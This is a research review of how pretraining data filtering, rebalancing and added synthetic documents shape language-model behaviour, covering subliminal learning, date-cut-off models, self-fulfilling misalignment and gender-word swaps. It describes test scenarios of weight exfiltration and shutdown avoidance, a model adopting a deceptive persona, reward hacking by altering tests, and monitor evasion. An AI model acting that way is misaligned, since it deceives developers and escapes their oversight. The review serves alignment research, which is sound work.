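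*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) lists several other cases in which narrow fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour broadly. The spread is fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a persona appears on the topics used in fine-tuning, $q_{\text{in}}$, with how often it appears on other topics, $q_{\text{out}}$. The two rates often follow a straight line once both have gone through the inverse of the normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

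$$\Phi^{-1}(q_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(q_{\text{in}})$$

The slope $b$ for an unsafe persona was steeper when fine-tuning changed only early layers than when it changed only late ones.

In both the city and the persona experiments, the model had already learned about the answer in pretraining, whether that was Paris or the historical figure. It then inferred which of the things it had learned about matched the new evidence. If a developer removed every story about a rebellious machine, scattered descriptions of AI systems as secretive, powerful and resentful of orders could evoke such a character only if the training data still contained something similar, perhaps a mutinous servant or an ungrateful son.

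### Traits in text that never mentions them

A model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no hints of it, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

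Their explanation relies on the two models having the same starting weights. In simplified form, let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\delta$. On any text whatever, the outputs of the two models then differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. One training step that makes the student imitate the teacher changes its weights by

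$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student can't move away from the teacher's change, even if the text has nothing to do with it. If the models start from different weights, the guarantee disappears, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that did.

Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary prose can carry a trait too. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, a student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. For eagles the difference was 11.1 points, but for three other animals it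 was small or not statistically significant. The difference for dolphins was still 18.1 points when all the sentences were attacks on dolphins.

Other researchers have found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were no instructions. The original model named wolves in 8.9%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but does not establish that it occurs in every model.

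*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that full fine-tuning did transmit a preference in a small model, contrary to Nief and colleagues. It also disagrees with Cloud and colleagues about the starting point. The researchers trained many teacher and student pairs from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and counted a run as a success if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student.

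| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, different starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
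| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer between different models is weak. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes work suggesting that natural language may carry traits between models better than numbers do. Related traits can also transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found that a teacher's favourite also made the student more likely to choose other colours from the same cluster.

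Part of the signal can be simply how often each number appears. In the Pythia models, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's produced 40 to 92% of the effect, although they kept none of the original order or context. In OLMo, they produced only 5 to 36%.

The danger is probably small for a developer who filters web text, because that text comes from many people and models, whereas each of these students trained on thousands of examples from one strongly biased teacher. Rewriting a corpus with a single model, as Maini and colleagues did to make harmful pages safer, is closer to the experiments. The rewriting model's tendencies could then pass to the new model through pages that look clean. Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing the rewriting model for unwanted traits may still work.

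### Models that stop at a date

A few groups have excluded all later culture by training models only on text from before a certain year. Economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, each trained on 80 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) later did the same with Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) with classical Chinese text from before 1840. Filtering by date is crude, but it doesn't require anyone to judge what a page means.

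In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built and tested TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes, and made a new tokenizer so that the model wouldn't start with modern vocabulary.

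To see what the model lacked, they measured its surprise at one-line descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{description and year})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

Surprise began to rise around the cut-off and stayed higher for later events, while a modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise. The team also tested TypewriterLM on 1,168 events from after 1913. It gave the right year and correct details for 0.1% of them, and correct details alone for 0.6%. These low scores partly reflect the model's general weakness, since it scored only 6.2% and 20.3% on events from before the cut-off. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cut-off, is a better test because it gave the right year and details for 34.5% of earlier events. For later events, it gave both for 0.0% and correct details alone for 0.9%. Neither model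 noticeably reconstructed the decades after its cut-off from earlier text.

Some later material got into TypewriterLM's training data because it was misdated. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to periodicals that began before 1913. The library's catalogue had given every volume of a periodical the date of its first volume. Later material has also got into the training data of other date-limited models. Talkie-1930 could name the person who was US president in 1936, and an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, would output "Digitized by Google".

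Post-training can also reintroduce a filtered concept, because sample answers written by a modern model bring in modern language and assumptions even if they mention no modern event. Luo and colleagues therefore built every answer from words in a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The paraphrase experiments suggest this caution was sensible.

It is less clear which older attitudes remain. The model certainly has the period's language. When the team rewrote the questions of a common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM reflects one possible worldview of 1913 and may produce offensive text, but they didn't measure its moral or political views. They also point out that later social values could have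 leaked in unnoticed, since a test about events wouldn't detect them. Any attitudes the model has will lean towards those of people whose books an American university collected.

All this makes the model much less capable. TypewriterLM correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth its size, and 77.4% for Qwen3-4B. A shortage of training text explains some of the gap, because nobody can collect more text from 1913.

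A corpus that ends in 1913 includes *Frankenstein* but not *R.U.R.*, HAL 9000 or any research on AI safety. Putting a model trained on it in a shutdown scenario would test whether the older stories are enough to produce a rebellious machine. Luo and colleagues didn't try this, and their model follows instructions so poorly that the result might be unclear.

### Which concepts a model is likely to rebuild

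The most striking of these results come from fine-tuning, and they probably overstate what a model could do with a concept that a filter had removed from its pretraining data. A model that has read about Paris can recognise it from a list of distances, but nobody has shown that a model could form the idea of such a city without having read about it. The fine-tuning examples also share a format and all support the same conclusion, while in a web corpus the hints are scattered among irrelevant and contradictory pages. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make inference harder in pretraining, though they add that more varied text might also make it easier.

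The pretraining experiments show more modest rebuilding. Models still knew many facts after the sentences stating them were removed, though good guessing probably helped somewhat, and they learned one rare grammatical pattern from related patterns after its own examples were removed. They knew almost nothing about events after a cut-off date. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also lacked most of the weapons-related biology, and scored no better than chance on the stricter of the two tests.

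The difference lies in how far the remaining text determines the missing part. Write $Z$ for the concept a developer wants to remove and $K$ for the text that is left. What $K$ still reveals about $Z$ is the mutual information

$$I(Z;K) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid K)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ to begin with and $H(Z\mid K)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading $K$. For an arbitrary detail, such as the date of a treaty or the exact mutation that makes a virus spread, other texts reveal very little, and deleting the statements deletes nearly everything. A stereotype about nurses is at the other extreme. Even without a single sentence that states it, a model can pick it up from which pronouns and names appear near the word "nurse" in millions of ordinary pages.

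The information in the remaining text sets an upper limit on what a model can rebuild, but the model may be unable to extract all of it. Luo and colleagues mention an extreme test proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which would check whether a system that knows only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. That science might contain the relevant evidence, but Einstein needed years to work out the theory from it.

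The parts of the rebellious machine story are common, and a model trained on texts about slave revolts, proud inventors and dangerous engines could combine them as easily as Mary Shelley's imitators did. Filtering is therefore unlikely to stop a model from telling the story when someone asks for it. It could still make the model less likely to tell the story unprompted, by reducing how often training texts about machines end in revolt.

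## Stories about dangerous AI: removal compared with counter-examples

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, is the most direct test of filtering out a cultural narrative, in this case the story of the rebellious machine. They trained one model on a corpus with almost no text about AI, and others on the full corpus plus millions of invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. Filtering made bad choices less common, but adding examples of good behavior reduced them much more.

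### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that writing about misaligned AI may help to cause misalignment. A model trained to predict text learns how different kinds of characters usually behave. When its prompt identifies it as an AI, it may behave like the AIs in its training data, many of which deceive people or resist being switched off. Fiction, research papers and news reports could all have this effect.

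Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, which also describes a real case. During training, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because the training corpus included transcripts from that research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. But those transcripts were a small and distinctive set of documents, so the case is weak evidence about a story spread across novels, reviews and jokes.

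Readers of Turner's post also questioned how much the fiction matters. Turner had cited a text about HAL 9000 as a strong influence on a model's answer about self-preservation. One reader replied that the next most influential text suggested the model understood self-preservation without such fiction.

### A blocklist for talk of AI

Tice and colleagues filtered documents by vocabulary and did not try to recognise stories about dangerous AI. Their program removed any document that named one of 32 fictional machines, such as Skynet, or one of 38 AI companies and safety organisations, or that used any of 151 general terms, such as "large language model". It removed other documents only if they contained, anywhere in the text, both a term for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a term with a threatening or related meaning, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

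The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, about 46.5 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the midtraining text. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of other documents to keep the amount of training the same.

They designed the list to catch all 230 documents in a labelled set that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. This doesn't mean that it caught every such document in the corpus. The team had found many of its examples by searching for science fiction terms, so the set probably contained few stories without them. Even a fresh random sample of 230 with no misses would be compatible with a filter that misses 1.3% of its targets, since

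$$0.987^{230} \approx 0.05$$

The list was much less precise, because the team accepted many false alarms in return for high recall. It removed a report on a public meeting about military ethics, and a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course just before a guest imagined war with another intelligent species. "Transformers", one of the terms that triggered it most often, can refer to electrical equipment as well as the networks behind language models. The team says such a list probably wouldn't suit a commercial training run.

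### How the models answered before post-training

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 were based on articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 on a textbook. Each question described a scenario with two choices, like the earlier one about designing a successor model. In another, the model finds a way to copy its weights to a server outside its developer's control and can either copy them or leave them where they are. The misaligned action usually offers something useful for almost any goal, such as more power or protection from shutdown.

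A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So the questions are clear enough, though a capable model could easily tell what they are testing.

The four main models each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Two of them also received synthetic documents, 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining. One model's documents described AI systems that took the misaligned action, while the other's described systems that took the aligned action and explained why they had rejected the misaligned one. The team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question. It generated none for the textbook questions, to test whether the effects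 would carry over to them.

Without filtering, the model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions and 40% of the textbook questions. Filtering lowered these rates to 31% and 22%. Adding the misalignment documents to the full corpus raised the rate on article questions to 51% and left the rate on textbook questions at 40%. Adding the alignment documents lowered the rates to 9% and 6%.

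A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model may have been confused by the questions rather than inclined towards misbehaviour. It also showed the strongest bias towards one answer position. Suppose a model chooses by position in a fraction $s$ of its answers and by content in the rest, where it picks the misaligned action at a rate $m$. Averaged over both orders of the answers, its score is

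$$r = \frac{s}{2} + (1-s)\,m$$

For most prompts, the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time, which corresponds to an $s$ of up to 0.2. With $m$ at 31%, an $s$ of 0.2 would give a score of about 35%, well short of 45%. Position bias therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, but plain guessing could explain more.

### Results after post-training

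All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The team also tested versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Prompted" means the team told the model before the question that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

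| Training data | Articles: base model | Articles: post-trained | Articles: post-trained, prompted | Textbook: base model | Textbook: post-trained | Textbook: post-trained, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered + misalignment, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 | 14.5 |
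| Unfiltered + misalignment, midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 59.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Unfiltered + misalignment, at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 67.9 | 39.0 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered + alignment, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| Unfiltered + alignment, midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Unfiltered + alignment, at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 8.7 |
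| Filtered + alignment, throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| Filtered + alignment, midtraining | 2.3 | 20.4 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 9.8 |
| Filtered + alignment, at the end | 2.8 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

Post-training improved the unfiltered model by about ten points but hardly changed the filtered one. On the article questions without a prompt, this cut the benefit of filtering from 14 points to 4. The benefit of the alignment documents survived much better, although most of the models trained on them got somewhat worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

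Filtering added little once a model had been trained on the alignment documents. It lowered the rates of most base models by a few points, but after post-training the filtered versions were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the unfiltered ones.

Another of the team's prompts gives some support to Turner's hypothesis. With only "You are an AI assistant" before the question, the unfiltered model's rate rose from 34.9% to 41.0% on the article questions and from 29.2% to 38.8% on the textbook questions. The filtered model's rates rose by at most about a percentage point. This would be expected if the unfiltered model had learned to associate AI in particular with bad behaviour. However, the same prompt made no difference to the model that had trained on misalignment documents throughout.

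After post-training, that model unexpectedly chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did, 26.9% against 34.9%. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues found with toxic forum posts. But when misalignment documents were added late, the rates of misaligned actions stayed well above the unfiltered model's.

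Chance differences between training runs could also be responsible. The models with late additions started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered one, while the odd model came from a separate run. Its misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, which the team couldn't explain. The filtered model also came from a separate run, and the team trained only one model of each kind. The paper's error margins reflect differences in prompt wording, not differences between runs. The 14-point benefit of filtering in the base models is probably too large to be chance, but the 4 points left after post-training could be.

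### Why fewer tokens had a larger effect

The researchers removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the pretraining corpus to make the filtered model, but added only 5 billion tokens of alignment documents. Including midtraining, filtering lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions by about 0.3 points per billion tokens removed. The alignment documents lowered it by about 6.5 points per billion when spread throughout training, and by nearly 88 points per billion when added at the end. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how much a text will change a model.

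Much of the difference probably comes from what the texts were about. Most of the flagged text mentioned AI without describing how an AI behaved when the stakes were high, whereas every synthetic document did exactly that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the flagged pretraining text, or 0.465 billion tokens, described such choices, and that the AI behaved badly in 80% of it. Adding 5 billion tokens of good examples would lower the bad share to

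$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.465}{0.465 + 5} \approx 7\%$$

Adding 5 billion tokens of bad examples would raise it only from 80% to 98%. This could explain why the alignment documents had the larger effect when spread throughout training. It doesn't explain why half a billion tokens of misalignment documents raised the base model's rate to 73.5% when they came at the end, so timing clearly matters as well.

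The form of the text also matters. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal machine companion. This worked much less well than the documents based on the test questions. Most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and these stories rarely involved decisions like those in the questions. If stories about villainous machines such as HAL 9000 have an equally weak effect, essays and research papers that discuss AI misbehaviour directly may influence models more. Nobody has tested this by filtering the two kinds of text separately.

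The result is less impressive because the questions closely matched the documents. Claude wrote both sets of questions from similar literature, so even the textbook questions were close to what the model had read. On a separate personality test, the alignment documents lowered base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but had little effect on broader traits such as extraversion.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) also found that adding text worked better than removing it. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. For others, they kept these documents and inserted short first-person comments into them and into an equal amount of harmless text. In each comment, an assistant with a fixed set of values reflected on what it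 had just read. The comments added 0.55% to the training data.

When the comments appeared from the start of pretraining, the finished models made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas about AI. Filtering alone did not have this effect. But Minder and colleagues removed harmful text of all kinds, so they didn't test removing stories about AI. They also found that adding the comments only at the end did not help with the dilemmas, while Tice's team got its lowest base-model rates from late additions. The two teams used different documents, tests and post-training, any of which might explain the disagreement.

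### What the filter removed besides the stories

Removing dark stories may not explain any of the 14-point improvement from filtering, because the list also took out neutral and favourable writing about AI, news about AI companies and much of the technical literature. Isolating the effect of the stories would require one model trained without the dark stories but with everything else about AI, and another trained without an equal amount of neutral AI text. The filtered model also trained on more repeated text than the unfiltered one, so a third model, trained with random documents removed, would be needed to control for this repetition.

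Filtering seems to have removed more than the model's bad expectations about AI. On the personality test, the filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and its answers were closer to random. Tice and colleagues think it had only a weak concept of how an AI system should behave.

This loss hardly affected its scores on standard tests. Averaged over seven tests, the post-trained models scored 0.49 without filtering and 0.48 with it. The models trained with alignment documents scored 0.45 when the documents were present throughout training and 0.47 when they were added late. Most of the decline came from a few tests. On PIQA, a test of physical reasoning, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.55 with alignment documents throughout, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. With one run per model, some of these changes may be due to chance.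 None of the seven tests measures what a model knows about AI, so the averages leave out the knowledge that the filter is most likely to reduce.

### Can a propensity be filtered after all?

The filtered base model chose misaligned actions less often, but the AI filter seems to share a weakness with toxicity filters, which changed default behaviour without giving lasting protection. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works poorly on propensities.

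Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model taught one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. All four models developed it, and neither filtering nor the alignment documents consistently protected against it. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model said that men should hold most positions of power.

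Training the finished models on harmless data had much less effect. After 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, their misalignment rates were roughly the same. So the changes survived this unrelated training, but they didn't stop a model from learning a bad persona from new examples.

The filter may have worked as well as it did because it targeted a subject, AI, which has a recognisable vocabulary, rather than tendencies such as deception and the desire for power, which don't. The filtered model could still learn about treachery, ambition and self-preservation from writing about people, but its training data contained less text connecting them with AI.

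### Ignorance and self-correction

A model with no knowledge of misalignment may also be less able to correct itself. In reward hacking, for example, a model gets a high score by cheating, such as by changing the test its code is supposed to pass. A model trained without text about reward hacking might be slower to try it. But developers often train models by trial and error on thousands of programming tasks. If an attempt succeeds by cheating, as may eventually happen, training then makes cheating more likely.

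What the model learns from that success could depend on how it interprets its own behaviour. If its training data explained reward hacking and why developers object to it, the model might recognise the cheating and avoid it in other tasks. Without that background, it would be less able to correct itself. Let $a$ be the chance that a bad behaviour appears during training and $b$ the chance that it then takes hold, so the overall risk is $ab$. Filtering cut the rate of misaligned answers to the article questions by 31%. If it cut $a$ by the same proportion, a 45% rise in $b$ would cancel the benefit.

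Nobody has measured $b$ for a filtered model. If ignorance made models much more vulnerable, one might expect the filtered model to have developed more emergent misalignment than the others, but it did not consistently do so. This experiment tests the argument only indirectly, because the fine-tuning data contained bad advice to people, not cheating at tasks. In support of the argument, Tice and colleagues cite studies in which explaining an undesirable behaviour during training kept it from spreading to other situations.

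They give similar reasons for not recommending the filter. Their alignment documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, while the filtered model has seen few such decisions of any kind. They also think the small extra benefit doesn't justify the effort of filtering a whole corpus and the risk of losing useful text. A model without that text would be less able to help with AI safety research or explain the dangers to the public.

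They would still consider filtering some technical material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same case in Transformer, arguing that a misaligned model that had to work out for itself how to evade security measures would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught. This filtering would remove technical knowledge but leave the stories about rebellious machines in place.

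### Objections from critics and tests on larger models

The AI Futures Project argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) that post-training influences a finished assistant far more than stories in the pretraining data do. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, and had faced complaints that such scenarios might teach AI to misbehave. It replied that Claude mostly acts like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, training on documents that described Claude as a reward hacker made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour largely removed the effect.

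Tice's team still found large differences after two stages of post-training, which partly answers this objection. But that post-training was modest. OLMo 3, which is about the same size but had fuller training, chose the misaligned action in only 15.2% of the article questions without a prompt, close to the 13.2% for the model trained with alignment documents throughout. Developers who already train their models well may therefore gain less from the documents.

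A test on a larger model also supports the critics. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice's alignment or misalignment documents. They then rewarded the models for correct answers in mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps.

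The order largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copies trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on alignment documents did better on a test for blackmail, while the one trained on misalignment documents did better on difficult moral trade-offs. In tests where the models carried out tasks, the three copies behaved about equally well on average. OpenAI suggests that reading either set of documents might make a model more aware of misalignment, which would make it easier to correct in later training. This could also explain the odd result for the smaller model that had misalignment documents throughout. OpenAI didn't train a filtered model, so its results show the effect of adding stories but not of removing them.

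Even a strong effect from added documents can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether models assigned ships to trade routes by following an invented charter or by maximising profit. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of text about following the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

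In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. This is a reason to treat all the two-choice results cautiously, because a model can give the right answer about how an AI should behave and then do something else. Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiments, now says its approach isn't a complete solution once a model goes through commercial post-training. It has moved from full pretraining to midtraining and is testing what survives long reinforcement learning.

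Other critics expect capable systems to become dangerous whatever text they are trained on. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and without being switched off, so a capable enough system could learn to seek power and avoid shutdown without examples in its training data. The filtered model's remaining misaligned choices are compatible with this view, but they could equally be guesses or patterns learned from writing about people. In the discussion of his post, Turner accepted that an advanced system would eventually learn about deception. His concern is that training on text in which AIs deceive people could make a model more inclined to deceive.

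Turner and the AI Futures Project agree that people should not stop writing about the dangers of AI. One more essay makes little difference among trillions of training tokens, and Turner added a note to his post asking readers to change how developers train models, not what people discuss. If stories about bad AI do shape models, the AI Futures Project sees an opportunity for developers to supply a million stories about good AI.

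## Counter-data: rebalancing, rewriting and adding text

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding documents about well-behaved AI changed a model more than removing most of the text about AI did. Counter-data leaves the unwanted pattern in the corpus but makes it less predictive of the text that follows. A developer can swap terms in the pattern, such as replacing "she" with "he", change how often existing texts appear in training, or add new texts.

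Researchers expect these methods to change the model in different ways. Swapping words targets a single association. If "he" and "she" follow "nurse" equally often, the job no longer helps predict the pronoun, so storing the link would not lower the training loss. Changing the proportions of two patterns in the data should shift which one the model produces by default, because the model learns how often each occurs, but it still learns both. New documents can add something the corpus lacked, such as a character for the model to play or a reason for behaving in a certain way. Rewriting combines these effects, as when Maini and colleagues kept the facts of harmful pages but added an explanation of the harm.

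### Swapping gendered words

Gender stereotypes were the first target. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced counterfactual data augmentation. Their program copied each training text, replaced the gendered words in the copy with their partners from a list, such as "actor" and "actress", and added the copy to the corpus. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of "the woman cleaned the kitchen", which gains a twin about a man. If a share $q$ of the sentences about nurses say "she", the share in the doubled corpus is

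$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ was before.

A crude swap can turn Queen Elizabeth into a king, and it doesn't distinguish between a "her" that should become "him" and one that should become "his". Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a careful version that used grammatical information and left words alone if they referred to a named person.

They measured bias in a small language model by comparing how likely it was to name an occupation $o$ after "He is a" and after "She is a", averaged over a set $O$ of occupations and several wordings. In simplified form,

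$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} \big|\ln P(o \mid \text{He is a}) - \ln P(o \mid \text{She is a})\big|$$

The careful swap cut this from 0.054 to 0.029, and the crude one cut it to 0.008. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 83.39 to 84.03 with the careful swap and to 83.63 with the crude one. But the test swapped the same words as the crude method, so it was bound to favour that method.

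Lu and colleagues also tried removing gender from a model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Doing this after training raised the language model's perplexity to 1,128, which made it useless. When they removed gender from another system before training, the system relearned the bias from the unchanged text. Bias generally grew as the loss fell, which suggests that models learn stereotypes because stereotypes help them predict.

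### The Pythia pronoun experiment

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested a pronoun swap during the pretraining of much larger models. They had saved copies of the models throughout training and the exact order of the data, so they could repeat the last part of training with a single change. For models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the final 21 billion tokens (7% of training) with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this with the final 63 billion tokens (21%).

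In the WinoBias test, the models chose which of two pronouns fitted a person in a sentence, such as a librarian greeted by a mover. A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means it showed no bias. The swap lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from choosing the stereotyped pronoun more often to choosing the opposite one more often. Bias also fell at every size on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a less stereotyped version. It fell most in the larger models, which were initially more biased. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, showed no major drop.

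But this replacement went only one way, so the models saw no masculine pronouns in the final stretch. A model that had learned to answer "her" every time would score 0.5 on WinoBias if half the questions concerned jobs stereotyped as female, so a score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a model has stopped linking jobs with genders. Always answering "her" can't explain the result for the largest model, which scored below 0.5. Biderman and colleagues also doubt whether CrowS-Pairs is reliable, because its results fluctuated during training.

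By then, 93% of the models' training had used ordinary pronouns. Text at the end of training seems to have a larger effect than its share of the corpus would suggest, as with the documents that Tice and colleagues added late.

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations in the test. This lowered bias again, but those documents did not account for all of it. Some of the stereotype probably comes from text in which no pronoun appears near a job title. Such links can be indirect. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models predicted that the person in a sentence was female 34.8% of the time when the sentence mentioned something associated with women that the person did not engage with, compared with 14.2% for a control sentence. Swapping words from a list of gendered terms leaves such links largely intact.

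### Does swapping work by forgetting?

When bias falls after a model is fine-tuned on text with swapped gender words, the swaps may not be the cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, fine-tuned two small models, BERT and Llama-3.2-1B, on news text with gender words swapped, with the original words, or with no gendered words. They measured bias with StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotypes.

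In BERT, the neutral text lowered the score to 50, as the swapped text did, but then pushed it towards the opposite stereotype. Even the original, stereotyped text lowered it somewhat. BERT learned nothing about gender from the neutral text, so that text must have changed the score by making the model forget some of what it had learned in pretraining. With the swapped text, however, the score settled near 50, so the swap had an effect beyond forgetting.

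The models that had become worst at predicting ordinary text also did worst at judging whether a film review was positive. Mixing in extra neutral text, a common remedy, made both problems worse. Liu and colleagues add that swapping can teach accidental links, because putting a pronoun in a new sentence also puts it next to harmless phrases such as "give us a call this afternoon".

These models trained only on a narrow set of news sentences. Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns within the ordinary pretraining mixture, so their model kept training on everything else it had learned. This probably explains why their method reduced performance so little.

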